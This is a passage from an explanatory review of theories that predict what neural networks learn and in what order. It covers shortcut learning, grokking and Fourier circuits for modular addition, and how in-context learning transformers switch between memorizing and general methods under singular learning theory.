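The calculation therefore predicts much of what word2vec learns and how well it performs on a task it wasn't trained for. The first three patterns correspond to biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. But people chose these labels by reading the words closest to each pattern, and by the hundredth pattern the words no longer had an obvious topic.

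Concepts that matter to a user may not match single patterns either. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference between verb forms such as "went" and "going" is spread over a handful of patterns. As the network learns more patterns, the signal for such a concept first gets clearer and then often noisier. Predicting when the network learns each pattern is therefore not yet enough to predict when it learns each concept.

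The order also depends on the loss, so it can't be predicted from the data alone. Karkada and colleagues attribute their clean, stepwise learning to how they weight the word pairs. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar equations to models that predict the next word, and reports that a different weighting of the squared error makes all the modes emerge at the same time.

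### From plateau to plateau in nonlinear networks

In a linear network, each plateau occurs near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, asked whether other networks learn in steps for the same reason. They proved that any point where a small network would stop learning is also a stopping point for a larger network of the same type, for instance with the extra units set to zero. They also proved that units with identical weights stay identical under gradient descent, so a large network can keep behaving like a small one. Training can then move from a saddle where the network effectively has one unit to a saddle where it has two, and so on, a pattern known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

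It leads to defining a function as simple if the architecture can express it with few units. The units are hidden neurons in a fully connected network, filters in a convolutional one and attention heads in an attention layer. A ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces, so its simple functions have few kinks.

Zhang and colleagues found two different causes of the steps. In linear networks the data set the pace, since strong modes grow faster in all units at once. In a simplified attention layer the random start matters more, because each head's growth rate rises with its own size. The equation dv/dt = v² has this property, and its solution is

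v(t) = 1 / (1/v₀ − t)

If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at t = 99. The second is then only at 0.038, so the initial 25% lead has grown to a 26-fold difference.

Because these causes differ, the two networks should respond differently to the same change. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulations with three modes, and the results agreed with the theory. Making all the modes equally strong removed the plateaus between steps in the linear network but not in the attention layer. Adding units shortened the plateaus in the attention layer and had little effect in the linear network.

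The theory's full analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks, and the steps disappear with large random starting weights and probably with tanh units. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyzes how training leaves the first saddle in deep ReLU networks. In the best escape direction, the largest component of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, a factor of 2 at the sixteenth layer. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the rest of training in deep networks as an open problem.

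Counting units may also be too crude to distinguish two goals. If following the nurse and following the lamp each take one attention head, they are equally simple by this measure. Which one is learned first must then depend on something else, such as the initial weights or how strongly each feature correlates with the target.

### Experiments on shortcuts

Image classifiers often rely on a background or texture when their designers wanted them to recognize an object. These features, which researchers call shortcuts, raise the same problem as the nurse example.

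Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss rather than the squared error. For two classes, the loss on an example whose correct answer is c is ln(1 + e^(−cf)), and the example's push on the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(cf))

This is 0.5 in an untrained network with f = 0. It falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, once the nurse feature alone has raised cf to 5. The lamp feature gets the same weak push, so it hardly develops even though it predicts the answer just as well. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect in cases where frequent features prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones.

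Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved that gradient starvation should occur when the training data have a certain statistical structure. They compare it to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904 but was responding to its trainer's unconscious movements. They also added a regularization term to the training objective to make features develop more independently, and report that it improved accuracy and robustness where starvation was the problem.

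Pezeshki and colleagues summarize a feature by its strength. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, object that this mixes up predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. The two-input model has the same ambiguity. While the weights are small, a feature's growth depends on its correlation with the target, which is

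α(2ρ − 1)

for a feature of amplitude α that is right with probability ρ. A nurse signal of amplitude 2 that is right 75% of the time scores 1, and so does a lamp signal of amplitude 1 that is always right.

To separate the two properties, Hermann and colleagues generated datasets with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its amplitude. After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, including many where they disagreed. Hermann and colleagues then subtracted the statistically optimal reliance on the shortcut from each network's measured reliance, because even an ideal classifier makes some use of an imperfect but informative feature.

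When the features were equally reliable, the networks favored the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favored the shortcut even when it was less reliable. In one setting, where the shortcut had 64 times the amplitude and was right 85% of the time, the bias increased with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. In an image test, the standard network ResNet-18 had to use the colors of a circle and a square. It relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape was less reliable.

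Linear networks showed almost no bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, but even one-layer regression favored the nurse in the cart example, because the training data differed. In their data, the features sometimes predicted different labels, so the examples determined the best linear weights, and amplitude affected only how quickly a network found them. In the cart's training data, the features always agree, so amplitude also affects the final weights.

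Hermann and colleagues also explain the bias theoretically for two-layer ReLU networks in the lazy regime, where a network's internal features barely change. A network can therefore come to rely on a shortcut without stepwise learning. This makes the bias more general, so observing a shortcut does not confirm that the dynamics described by the mode equation caused it.

### Whether the first feature stays

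A feature that a network learns first need not become its lasting goal. Suppose the nurse stands at the right door in only a fraction ρ of training episodes, while the lamp is always right. In the squared-weight model, the nurse still develops first if ρ is above 75%, and for a while the cart follows her. During this plateau, the push on the lamp's weight is

1 − (2ρ − 1)²

compared with 1 if there were no nurse at all. At ρ = 90% this is 0.36. The lamp's weight keeps growing and, as it takes over, the error that supported the nurse's weight vanishes and that weight shrinks to zero. The early proxy was only a stage.

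At ρ = 98% the push is about 0.08, so the lamp feature takes about 13 times as long to develop as it would on its own. At ρ = 100% the push is zero, and the cart keeps following nurses however long it trains. The formula shows how much weight training gives to rare evidence in only one toy network, but it is broadly consistent with the large effect of the few randomized levels in CoinRun. A forecast should also account for the length of training, because at 98% agreement the cart follows nurses early in training and lamps later.

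The amount of data can have a similar effect. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and of the data given that rule. The theory predicts that a network will keep using a simple shortcut until it has enough examples for a more complex feature to shorten the combined description. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that networks used changed in the predicted order. If two features always agree in the data, the more complex one does not shorten the description, so more data of the same kind would not make the network switch to it.

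Replacement can also fail when the evidence is present but noisy. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites research in which transformers favored simple functions so strongly that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the models failed to learn the correct rule.

All these forecasts require someone to describe the candidate features first. In the cart model, "nurse" and "lamp" are separate inputs with known amplitudes, and Hermann and colleagues built their two features into the data. A real cart receives pixels, and no single pixel represents "nurse". The word2vec result partly avoids this problem because its patterns come from the word counts and nobody has to propose them, but its inputs are already words.

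Measuring a candidate's availability may be easier than thinking of the candidate. Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with pairs of equally predictive image features, in which the trained network usually favored the feature that a linear readout could already extract better from the untrained network. An engineer could make that measurement on a cart before training, but would have to suspect the nurse first, so the measurement would miss any proxy that nobody had thought of.

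### Reinforcement learning

None of these solutions covers reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues mention that other researchers have seen stepwise learning curves there and suggest that a broader theory might include them. One obstacle is that the mode equation assumes that the correlations in the data are fixed, while an agent changes its own data as it learns. Once a cart begins to follow nurses, it will spend more time near them. This changes how often it sees a nurse without a lit lamp, and therefore how strongly each feature correlates with reward.

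The closest link is Brown and Young's model of their maze agents. It has the same form as one-layer regression from zero, with the matrix S in place of the amplitudes. If S made color twice as available as shape and kept the two separate, an agent trained on a single colored object would attach 80% of the object's value to its color and 20% to its shape, as with the nurse and the lamp. But Brown and Young had to fit S to trained agents, and nobody has yet derived such a matrix from an agent's architecture and environment.

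## Modular addition, where theory and circuit analysis describe the same network

Most theories of learning order start from features that someone has already named, such as the lamp and the nurse. But for one small task, addition modulo p, researchers found the features by reverse-engineering trained networks, and theorists then worked out why training produces them. The answer c is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so with p = 7, the sum of 3 and 5 is 1.

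### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, artificially generated datasets. Performance on held-out examples could jump from chance to perfect long after a network had overfitted its training examples. They called this jump grokking.

A network that has memorized its training pairs gives the same answers in training as one that can add, but the two differ on pairs left out of training. One explanation for the switch from memorizing to adding involves weight decay, a part of the learning rule that steadily shrinks all the weights and so favors solutions that work with small ones. Memorizing takes more weight for every extra example, whereas a circuit for addition needs the same amount however many examples there are. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, Varma and colleagues used this account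 in 2023 to predict a new effect, "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalize goes back to memorizing when training continues on too few examples. They then confirmed the prediction by experiment.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this idea to produce grokking in image, language and molecule tasks, and to eliminate it in arithmetic tasks.

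### A circuit made of circles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. It soon fitted the training pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also answered nearly all the others correctly. They then worked out how the network computed its answers.

The network places the numbers around a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, so k is how many times the numbers wind around the circle before returning to the start. With w for 2πk/p, the calculation has three steps:

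1. The input weights turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle of the network multiplies these values to add the angles, for example through cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer c, again through a trigonometric identity, and add up the results for several frequencies.

Each answer therefore receives the score

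score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where α_k is the weight of frequency k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, with equal weights, the scores are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
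| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores about 0.38 higher than the runners-up. Adding frequency 2 raises the lead to about 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. Combining frequencies helps more when p is larger. At p = 113, the lead from any single frequency is only 0.0015. For instance, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

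Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its scores. To test whether the network used these frequencies, they removed parts of its calculation (ablation). Removing any one of the five from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

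### Watching the circuit form

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could look for it earlier in training, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, and it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the scores, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

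For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The circuit was therefore growing while the network still failed on new pairs. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, weight decay removed the memorized solution, and test performance finally jumped. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks did not grok.

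These measures give earlier warning than test accuracy, but they depend on an analysis of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that tries all 56 distinct frequencies, so it does not require knowing which ones the network will use, but it still requires knowing that the solution will consist of frequencies. The researchers also could not predict when the jump would happen.

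### Why each unit uses one frequency

The circuit analysis did not explain why a network should use circles. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, point out that other weights without this pattern fit every pair equally well. To explain why training doesn't produce them, they use the margin, which is the smallest lead the right answer has over the highest-scoring wrong answer on any pair. Larger weights increase the margin, so they compare networks with the same total weight size. An earlier theorem shows that networks which minimize the loss plus a very small penalty on weight size approach the largest possible margin.

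Morwani and colleagues calculated which weights achieve this in a network with one hidden layer, whose units each contribute

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score of answer c. Here u, v and w are lists with one weight per number. A Fourier transform rewrites each list as a sum of waves. A unit's average contribution to the margin then becomes a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three strengths, one from each list. The size limit, however, applies to the sum of the squared strengths. A frequency that receives a share s of the unit's budget therefore contributes in proportion to s^(3/2). If the unit spends everything on one frequency, it gets 1. If it divides the budget equally between two, it gets 2 × 0.5^(3/2) ≈ 0.71. The best unit uses a single frequency.

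Across the whole network, by contrast, the best solution uses every frequency. In the p = 7 example, the lead is 0.38 with one frequency and 1.60, or 0.80 per frequency, with two. With all three, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, so the lead is 3.5, or about 1.17 per frequency. For a fixed amount of weight, the margin is therefore largest when the network spreads the weight over all the frequencies.

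In experiments with p = 71, trained networks of this type approached the predicted margin. Each unit used almost exactly one frequency, and together the units covered every frequency. When Morwani and colleagues used ordinary ReLU units and an ordinary weight penalty, a typical unit still had about 90% of the power in its input weights at one frequency.

The theorem explains the form of the transformer's features better than their number, since Nanda and colleagues' network used only five of its 56 possible frequencies. It also assumes squaring units, an unusual weight penalty and training on all the pairs. Because of that last assumption, it cannot explain grokking, in which a network fits its training pairs well before it gets unseen pairs right.

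### Grokking as a phase transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, study networks that have trained with random noise for so long that their statistics no longer change. They can then calculate how probable each setting of a unit's weights is. Let Φ be the strength of one frequency in a unit's input weights. Up to constants, the negative logarithm of the probability has the form

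S(Φ) = Φ − gΦ² + hΦ³

and lower values are more probable. The first term comes from weight decay. The second reflects how much the frequency helps to reduce the remaining error, and the third comes from an extra penalty on large weights, which Rubin and colleagues chose to keep the calculation simple.

If h = 1 and g = 2, S equals Φ(1 − Φ)², which is zero at Φ = 0 and Φ = 1 and positive in between. When g is below 2, a unit will most likely ignore the frequency. When g rises above 2, the most probable strength jumps to slightly above 1, while intermediate strengths remain improbable. Physicists call such a jump between separate states a first-order phase transition. Φ is its order parameter, the quantity that shows which state a unit is in.

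The units don't all switch at once, because the coefficient g depends on the remaining error and drops as soon as some units start to reduce that error. This holds the network at the transition, with some units specialized and others not. Rubin and colleagues compare this to water droplets in vapor, which relieve the pressure that made them form. For p = 401, they calculate that the mixed state begins when the noise variance has fallen to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, by which point the error has dropped by 30%. Below that variance, practically all units are specialized.

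This need not conflict with the gradual growth that Nanda and colleagues observed, because they followed one network through time, whereas Rubin and colleagues compare fully trained networks at different noise levels. The phase-transition theory also leaves out much of what makes grokking distinctive, because its main approximation removes the gap between training and test performance. Its support for modular addition is indirect. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks to test the theory on another task, but for modular addition they solved their equations numerically and noted that the resulting weights agree with Andrey Gromov's published experiments.

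### The order in which frequencies appear

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the path of training rather than its end point. It covers two-layer networks with very small starting weights. In these networks, a few units are active and most are dormant, meaning their weights are too small to affect the output. Training alternates between two steps.

In the first step, each dormant unit adjusts the direction of its weights to increase its utility,

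U(θ) = average of f(x; θ) · r(x)

where f is the unit's own output and r is the error that the active units leave. Utility is high when the unit's output would cancel much of that error. It also determines how fast the unit grows, and eventually one unit becomes large enough to matter. In the second step, the active units quickly reduce the loss as far as they can together. This leaves a new error, and the remaining dormant units start again. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the first step is a plateau and the second is the drop that follows it.

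For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represent the number a by a fixed list of p values, shifted cyclically by a places, with a Fourier coefficient x̂_k for each frequency k. They prove that a unit has the highest utility when it uses only the frequency whose coefficient is largest in magnitude, and that this maximum utility is proportional to |x̂_k|³. Six or more units can then reproduce that frequency completely. Fitting the remaining error is the same problem without that frequency, so the network learns frequencies in order of decreasing coefficient magnitude. All else being equal, halving a coefficient makes the estimated wait eight times as long.

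They tested this with p = 20 and a list made of three waves, with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. According to their formula, the loss should start at 6.56 and drop to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero. In the experiment, the network learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5. A simulation of the two-step procedure from the same starting weights closely matched the course of gradient descent.

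An engineer could make this forecast before training, using only the way the numbers are encoded. It resembles the order in which a linear network learns its modes, but this task requires a nonlinear network. The forecast does not cover Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which has more layers and learned from only part of the table. It also would not have ranked that network's frequencies, because the transformer received each number as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which has equal coefficients at every frequency.

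In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extend the result to longer sequences and to any finite group, which is a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone. The rotations and reflections of a triangle are an example in which order matters. Irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that reproduce how the operations combine, take the place of frequencies. They prove that a two-layer network starting from tiny weights learns these representations one at a time, in an order that the encoding determines. They also show that such a network needs a width of about 2^k to combine k operations perfectly. For 16 operations that is about 65,000 units, whereas a recurrent network can combine them in 16 steps and a deep network in about four layers.

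*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also gives proofs for general groups. It cites another 2026 analysis that explains, for modular addition, why each unit settles on one frequency and why grokking occurs.

### Which tradition contributed what

Circuit analysis came first. Morwani and colleagues proved their theorem to explain features that Nanda and colleagues had already found. Kunin and colleagues made a new prediction about the order of frequencies in their experiment, but they too knew from earlier circuit analyses to look for frequencies. Without that knowledge, a theorist might not have thought to apply a Fourier transform to the weights.

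Theory has since helped circuit analysis in return. Gromov had constructed by hand the weights of a network that performs modular addition. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a network trained on a larger arithmetic task and compares one of its neurons with this construction. Across all pairs of inputs, the neuron's activity almost perfectly matched the predicted pattern at frequency 11. Simon and colleagues hope for this kind of mutual support between learning mechanics and interpretability. Kunin and Simon both worked on alternating gradient flows.

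### What differs from run to run

Nanda and colleagues trained four more transformers that differed from the first only in their random seed. All four used the same kind of circuit, but with different frequencies:

- 2, 9, 19 and 31
- 40, 44 and 53
- 31, 45, 49 and 52
- 17, 32, 42 and 51

Because of a symmetry in the task, no theory based on the recipe alone can predict which frequencies a particular run will use. Doubling every number modulo 7 keeps every sum correct. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2. A wave of frequency 1 in the doubled numbers is a wave of frequency 2 in the original ones. The complete task therefore favors neither frequency, and the choice between them depends on chance.

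The algorithm can vary too. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the circuit that adds angles the clock. In a transformer whose attention they had fixed, so that it could not easily multiply its inputs, they found another algorithm that they call the pizza. It takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b on the circle. The direction of the midpoint reveals a + b, but its distance from the center depends on a − b, so the score becomes

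|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With p = 7 and frequency 1, the clock gives the right answer a lead of 0.38 for every pair. The pizza's lead is 0.23 for 3 + 5 but only 0.08 for 2 + 6, although both sums equal 1 modulo 7. When a and b lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the center and its direction is hard to read.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference in networks with p = 59. When they kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. They also report that networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as width and attention strength change. Some networks, they found, run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel or use more complicated methods.

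Two networks that add correctly give the same answers even if they use different algorithms, but they can respond differently to the same damage. With three circles left, the clock network still answered every pair correctly, while the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With only one circle left, the pizza network failed completely at particular values of a − b.

### When training leaves the rule open

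If we know that a network adds correctly, we don't need to know its frequencies or algorithm to predict its answers. There are only p² possible inputs, each with one right answer, so all networks that add correctly compute the same function. Knowing that the network adds correctly is therefore enough to pass the test for macroscopic variables when the goal is to predict answers.

Whether a cart learns to head for the lamp or the nurse may also depend on its random starting weights. But that difference changes where the cart goes on a new ward, whereas replacing one frequency with another leaves all of the modular addition network's answers unchanged.

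The same problem can arise in arithmetic. Suppose p = 7 and the training set contains only the 28 pairs whose ordinary sum is at most 6. A network could learn addition modulo 7, or it could learn ordinary addition and answer 6 whenever the sum is larger. Both rules fit all 28 pairs but disagree on each of the other 21. For 3 + 5, addition modulo 7 gives 1 and the other rule gives 6. Nanda and colleagues' transformer also had to fill in missing pairs, but those were scattered over the whole addition table, and the main alternative to modular addition was memorization.

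The derivations by Morwani, Rubin, Kunin and their colleagues all rely on the symmetry of the complete table, so they do not apply to the 28 pairs. Margin maximization might still help, since it ranks solutions that fit the training data equally well. A theorist could look for the weights with the largest margin on the 28 pairs and calculate the network's output for 3 + 5. This would predict behavior outside training, but it would require a new calculation without the symmetry that made the original one solvable.

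## Predicting which of two algorithms a transformer adopts

A choice like the one between those two addition rules also arises in small transformers that do in-context learning, which means solving problems from examples in the prompt. The weights stay fixed while the transformer reads the prompt, so it has to learn during training how to use the examples. It can memorize the training problems and look for the one that fits, or it can learn a general procedure that also works on new problems.

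### A memorizer and a general method

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used tasks for which both methods have exact formulas. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with an input x and a target y = w·x + noise, and the transformer predicts every target from the examples before it. The researchers drew M tasks at random from a bell curve and trained the transformer only on those, with fresh inputs and noise each time.

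The memorizer estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks,

ŵ = Σ p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−E_i / 2σ²)

where E_i is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. No method has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. The general method is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples and pulls the estimate slightly toward zero:

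ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X and y are the inputs and targets in the prompt. Ridge regression is the best method for tasks drawn from the whole bell curve, and it does not use the M training tasks.

Suppose w is a single number, the training tasks are w = 2 and w = −1, and σ² is 0.25. A prompt from a new task with w = 1 begins with the example x = 1, y = 1. The memorizer gives nearly all its weight to the closer training task and estimates 1.99, while ridge regression estimates 1/1.25 = 0.8. After four such examples, the ridge estimate is 0.94, but the memorizer's estimate is even closer to 2. The memorizer does better on the training task w = 2, where a first example of x = 1, y = 2 leads it to estimate 2.00, while ridge regression estimates only 1.6.

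With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' eight-layer transformer performed like the memorizer. With more tasks, it did much better than the memorizer on new problems, although copying the memorizer would have lowered its training loss. When they increased the number of training prompts but kept the number of tasks fixed, the transformer became more like the memorizer below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which did not change when they trained that model four times as long.

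A theory that ranks solutions only by training loss would predict the memorizer for any finite number of tasks, so predicting the threshold requires a second quantity.

### The free energy formula

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, provides one. It covers statistical models in which many different parameter settings produce the same function, as they do in neural networks. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. After n samples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss per sample, measured as a negative log likelihood. Adding this up over the neighborhood of a solution gives a weight Z, and the free energy F is −log Z. To leading order,

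F ≈ nL + λ log n

and the neighborhood with the lower free energy is more probable. A difference of 1 in F makes it about 2.7 times as probable.

The term nL measures the solution's misfit to the data, and its weight grows with the number of samples. The term λ log n penalizes complexity. Its coefficient λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a complexity measure for neural networks.

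To define λ, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the solution's. As the tolerance ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the full formula, which also has a factor that depends on the logarithm of ε. With n samples, a setting whose loss is more than about 1/n higher loses most of its probability. The neighborhood's effective volume is therefore V(1/n), or about n^(−λ), so that

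Z ≈ e^(−nL) · n^(−λ)

and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula for F.

With one parameter w and a loss of w², the loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ = ½. A loss of w⁴ gives a flatter valley, with λ = ¼. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the volume shrinks by a factor of 100 in the w² valley but only 10 in the w⁴ valley. If the loss is quadratic in all d directions, λ = d/2. Directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss add nothing to λ, so λ is roughly half the number of parameters that must stay near particular values to keep the loss low.

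The balance between the two terms changes with n. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ that is 20 higher. At n = 5,000 its lower loss is worth 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, but its complexity costs 20 × ln 5,000 ≈ 170, so the simple solution is far more probable. The two sides balance when

0.01n = 20 ln n

which happens near n = 19,800. From these terms alone, the probability of the complex solution would rise from 10% to 90% between about 19,540 and 20,030 samples.

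The lamp-following and nurse-following carts have the same L, so nL cancels and the odds in favor of the nurse-follower are n raised to the power λ(lamp) − λ(nurse). With a difference of 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the odds are 100 to 1. The shape of the loss around each solution might therefore distinguish the two carts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes evidence that the LLC can differ between models with similar training losses. The formula is less reliable when the difference in λ is this small, because it leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the effect of the prior. These terms could easily change the odds by a factor of 100.

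### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues' method starts at the trained parameters w*, lets them wander under gradient descent with added noise, and records how far the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ (average L(w) − L(w*))

The factor β sets how strongly the data constrain the parameters' movement. In a bowl-shaped loss with d curved directions, the average rise in loss is d/(2nβ), so the estimate is d/2, the correct value. The parameters can move along flat directions without raising the loss, so flat directions lower the estimate.

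A weak pull toward w* keeps the sampling local. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* recommends choosing the pull's strength so that the sampling covers the whole minimum but does not reach neighboring ones. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the sampling can take many passes through the data to settle, and proposes a different measure of local volume that needs only a few samples.

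The estimates depend on such choices. In the experiments described next, the researchers used eight runs of 4,000 steps for each network, discarded the first 2,500 steps of each, and set nβ to 30. One standard test suggested that most runs had not settled. The researchers set this result aside because the remaining drift was below 2% for 22 of 25 networks. They used the same settings for every network, so comparisons between networks are probably more trustworthy than individual estimates.

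### Transformers that leave the general method

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the free energy formula to the regression tasks. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters separately for each of 24 task counts, from one to infinitely many, using the same starting parameters each time.

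With very few tasks, the transformer went straight to the memorizer. With 362 or more, it approached ridge regression and stayed there through all 150,000 training steps. With 16 to 128 tasks, its loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression and then climbed back to the memorizer's level. The loss began to rise at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. With 182 or 256 tasks, the transformer ended between the memorizer and ridge regression.

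Carroll and colleagues explain this by looking at how the two solutions change with M. A memorizer has to store every task, so its λ should grow with M. Its advantage in loss should shrink, because a large set of random tasks resembles the normal distribution they were drawn from. With few tasks, the memorizer has lower loss and lower λ, so the transformer adopts it from the start. With more tasks, the memorizer has lower loss but higher λ, so the transformer should adopt the general method first and switch to the memorizer later, as in the numerical example. With very many tasks, the switch would come too late for the experiment to show it.

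Carroll and colleagues then used the formulas for the two methods to confirm that the loss gap narrows as M grows. The estimated λ of the memorizing transformers rose with M and crossed the λ of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary general solutions appeared. But above 32 tasks the estimated λ stopped rising, which they had not expected. They suspect that the transformers only partially implement the memorizer.

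This supports the direction of the argument, but it isn't a numerical forecast. Carroll and colleagues did not calculate the step at which any transformer would switch, and they needed networks that had already been trained to estimate λ. The formula also doesn't explain the switch from memorizing to generalizing in grokking. If both solutions fit the training data and the general one is simpler, the two leading terms favor the general one from the start. Carroll and colleagues say the omitted terms could account for such a transition.

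### A forecast without the weights

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) turned the trade-off between loss and complexity into a quantitative prediction. The paper studied regression and two other kinds of task. In one, the prompt lists the colors of balls drawn from an urn, and the transformer predicts the next color. The memorizer compares the color counts with the urns from training, while the general method estimates the mix from the counts alone. In the other, the transformer labels an item given other labeled items in its prompt. It can recall the label from training or copy it from the matching item in the prompt.

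For a transformer trained for N steps on D tasks, they write the log odds of the memorizer over the general method as

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is the memorizer's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues compute it from the two ideal methods, without using a transformer. ΔK is the memorizer's extra complexity. To measure complexity, they write each method as a short program with any data it needs, compress the package with four standard tools and take the smallest result. The memorizer's package includes a table of all the training tasks, so its size grows with D. They raise each size to a power β before taking the difference.

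They fit only the constants α, β and γ. A larger α means that the network extracts less evidence from each additional training step, and γ sets how much the evidence counts. The forecast for the transformer's output is a weighted average,

σ(η) × memorizer's prediction + (1 − σ(η)) × general method's prediction

where σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) converts the log odds into a probability. The general method dominates early in training because it is simpler. As N grows, the memorizer's lower loss outweighs its complexity, and the two methods have equal weight at

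N* = [ΔK / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, halving the loss advantage would quadruple the time until the switch. Adding tasks increases ΔK and reduces ΔL, so N* should grow faster than linearly with D.

The complexity penalty here is fixed, while the one in the free energy formula grows with log n. Complexity here is also a property of a program, whereas λ is a property of a region in one network's parameter space. Carroll and colleagues therefore needed trained networks to estimate complexity, but Wurgaft and colleagues can calculate it from the two algorithms.

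They tested the forecast on 72 maps. Each map covers 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks and records the transformer's behavior at many points in training. The maps differ in the kind of task, prompt length, number of dimensions and network width. They fitted the constants on 80% of the combinations of N and D and tested on the other 20%. They also scored each transformer from 0, if its outputs matched the general method, to 1, if they matched the memorizer, and compared this score with the predicted probability of the memorizer.

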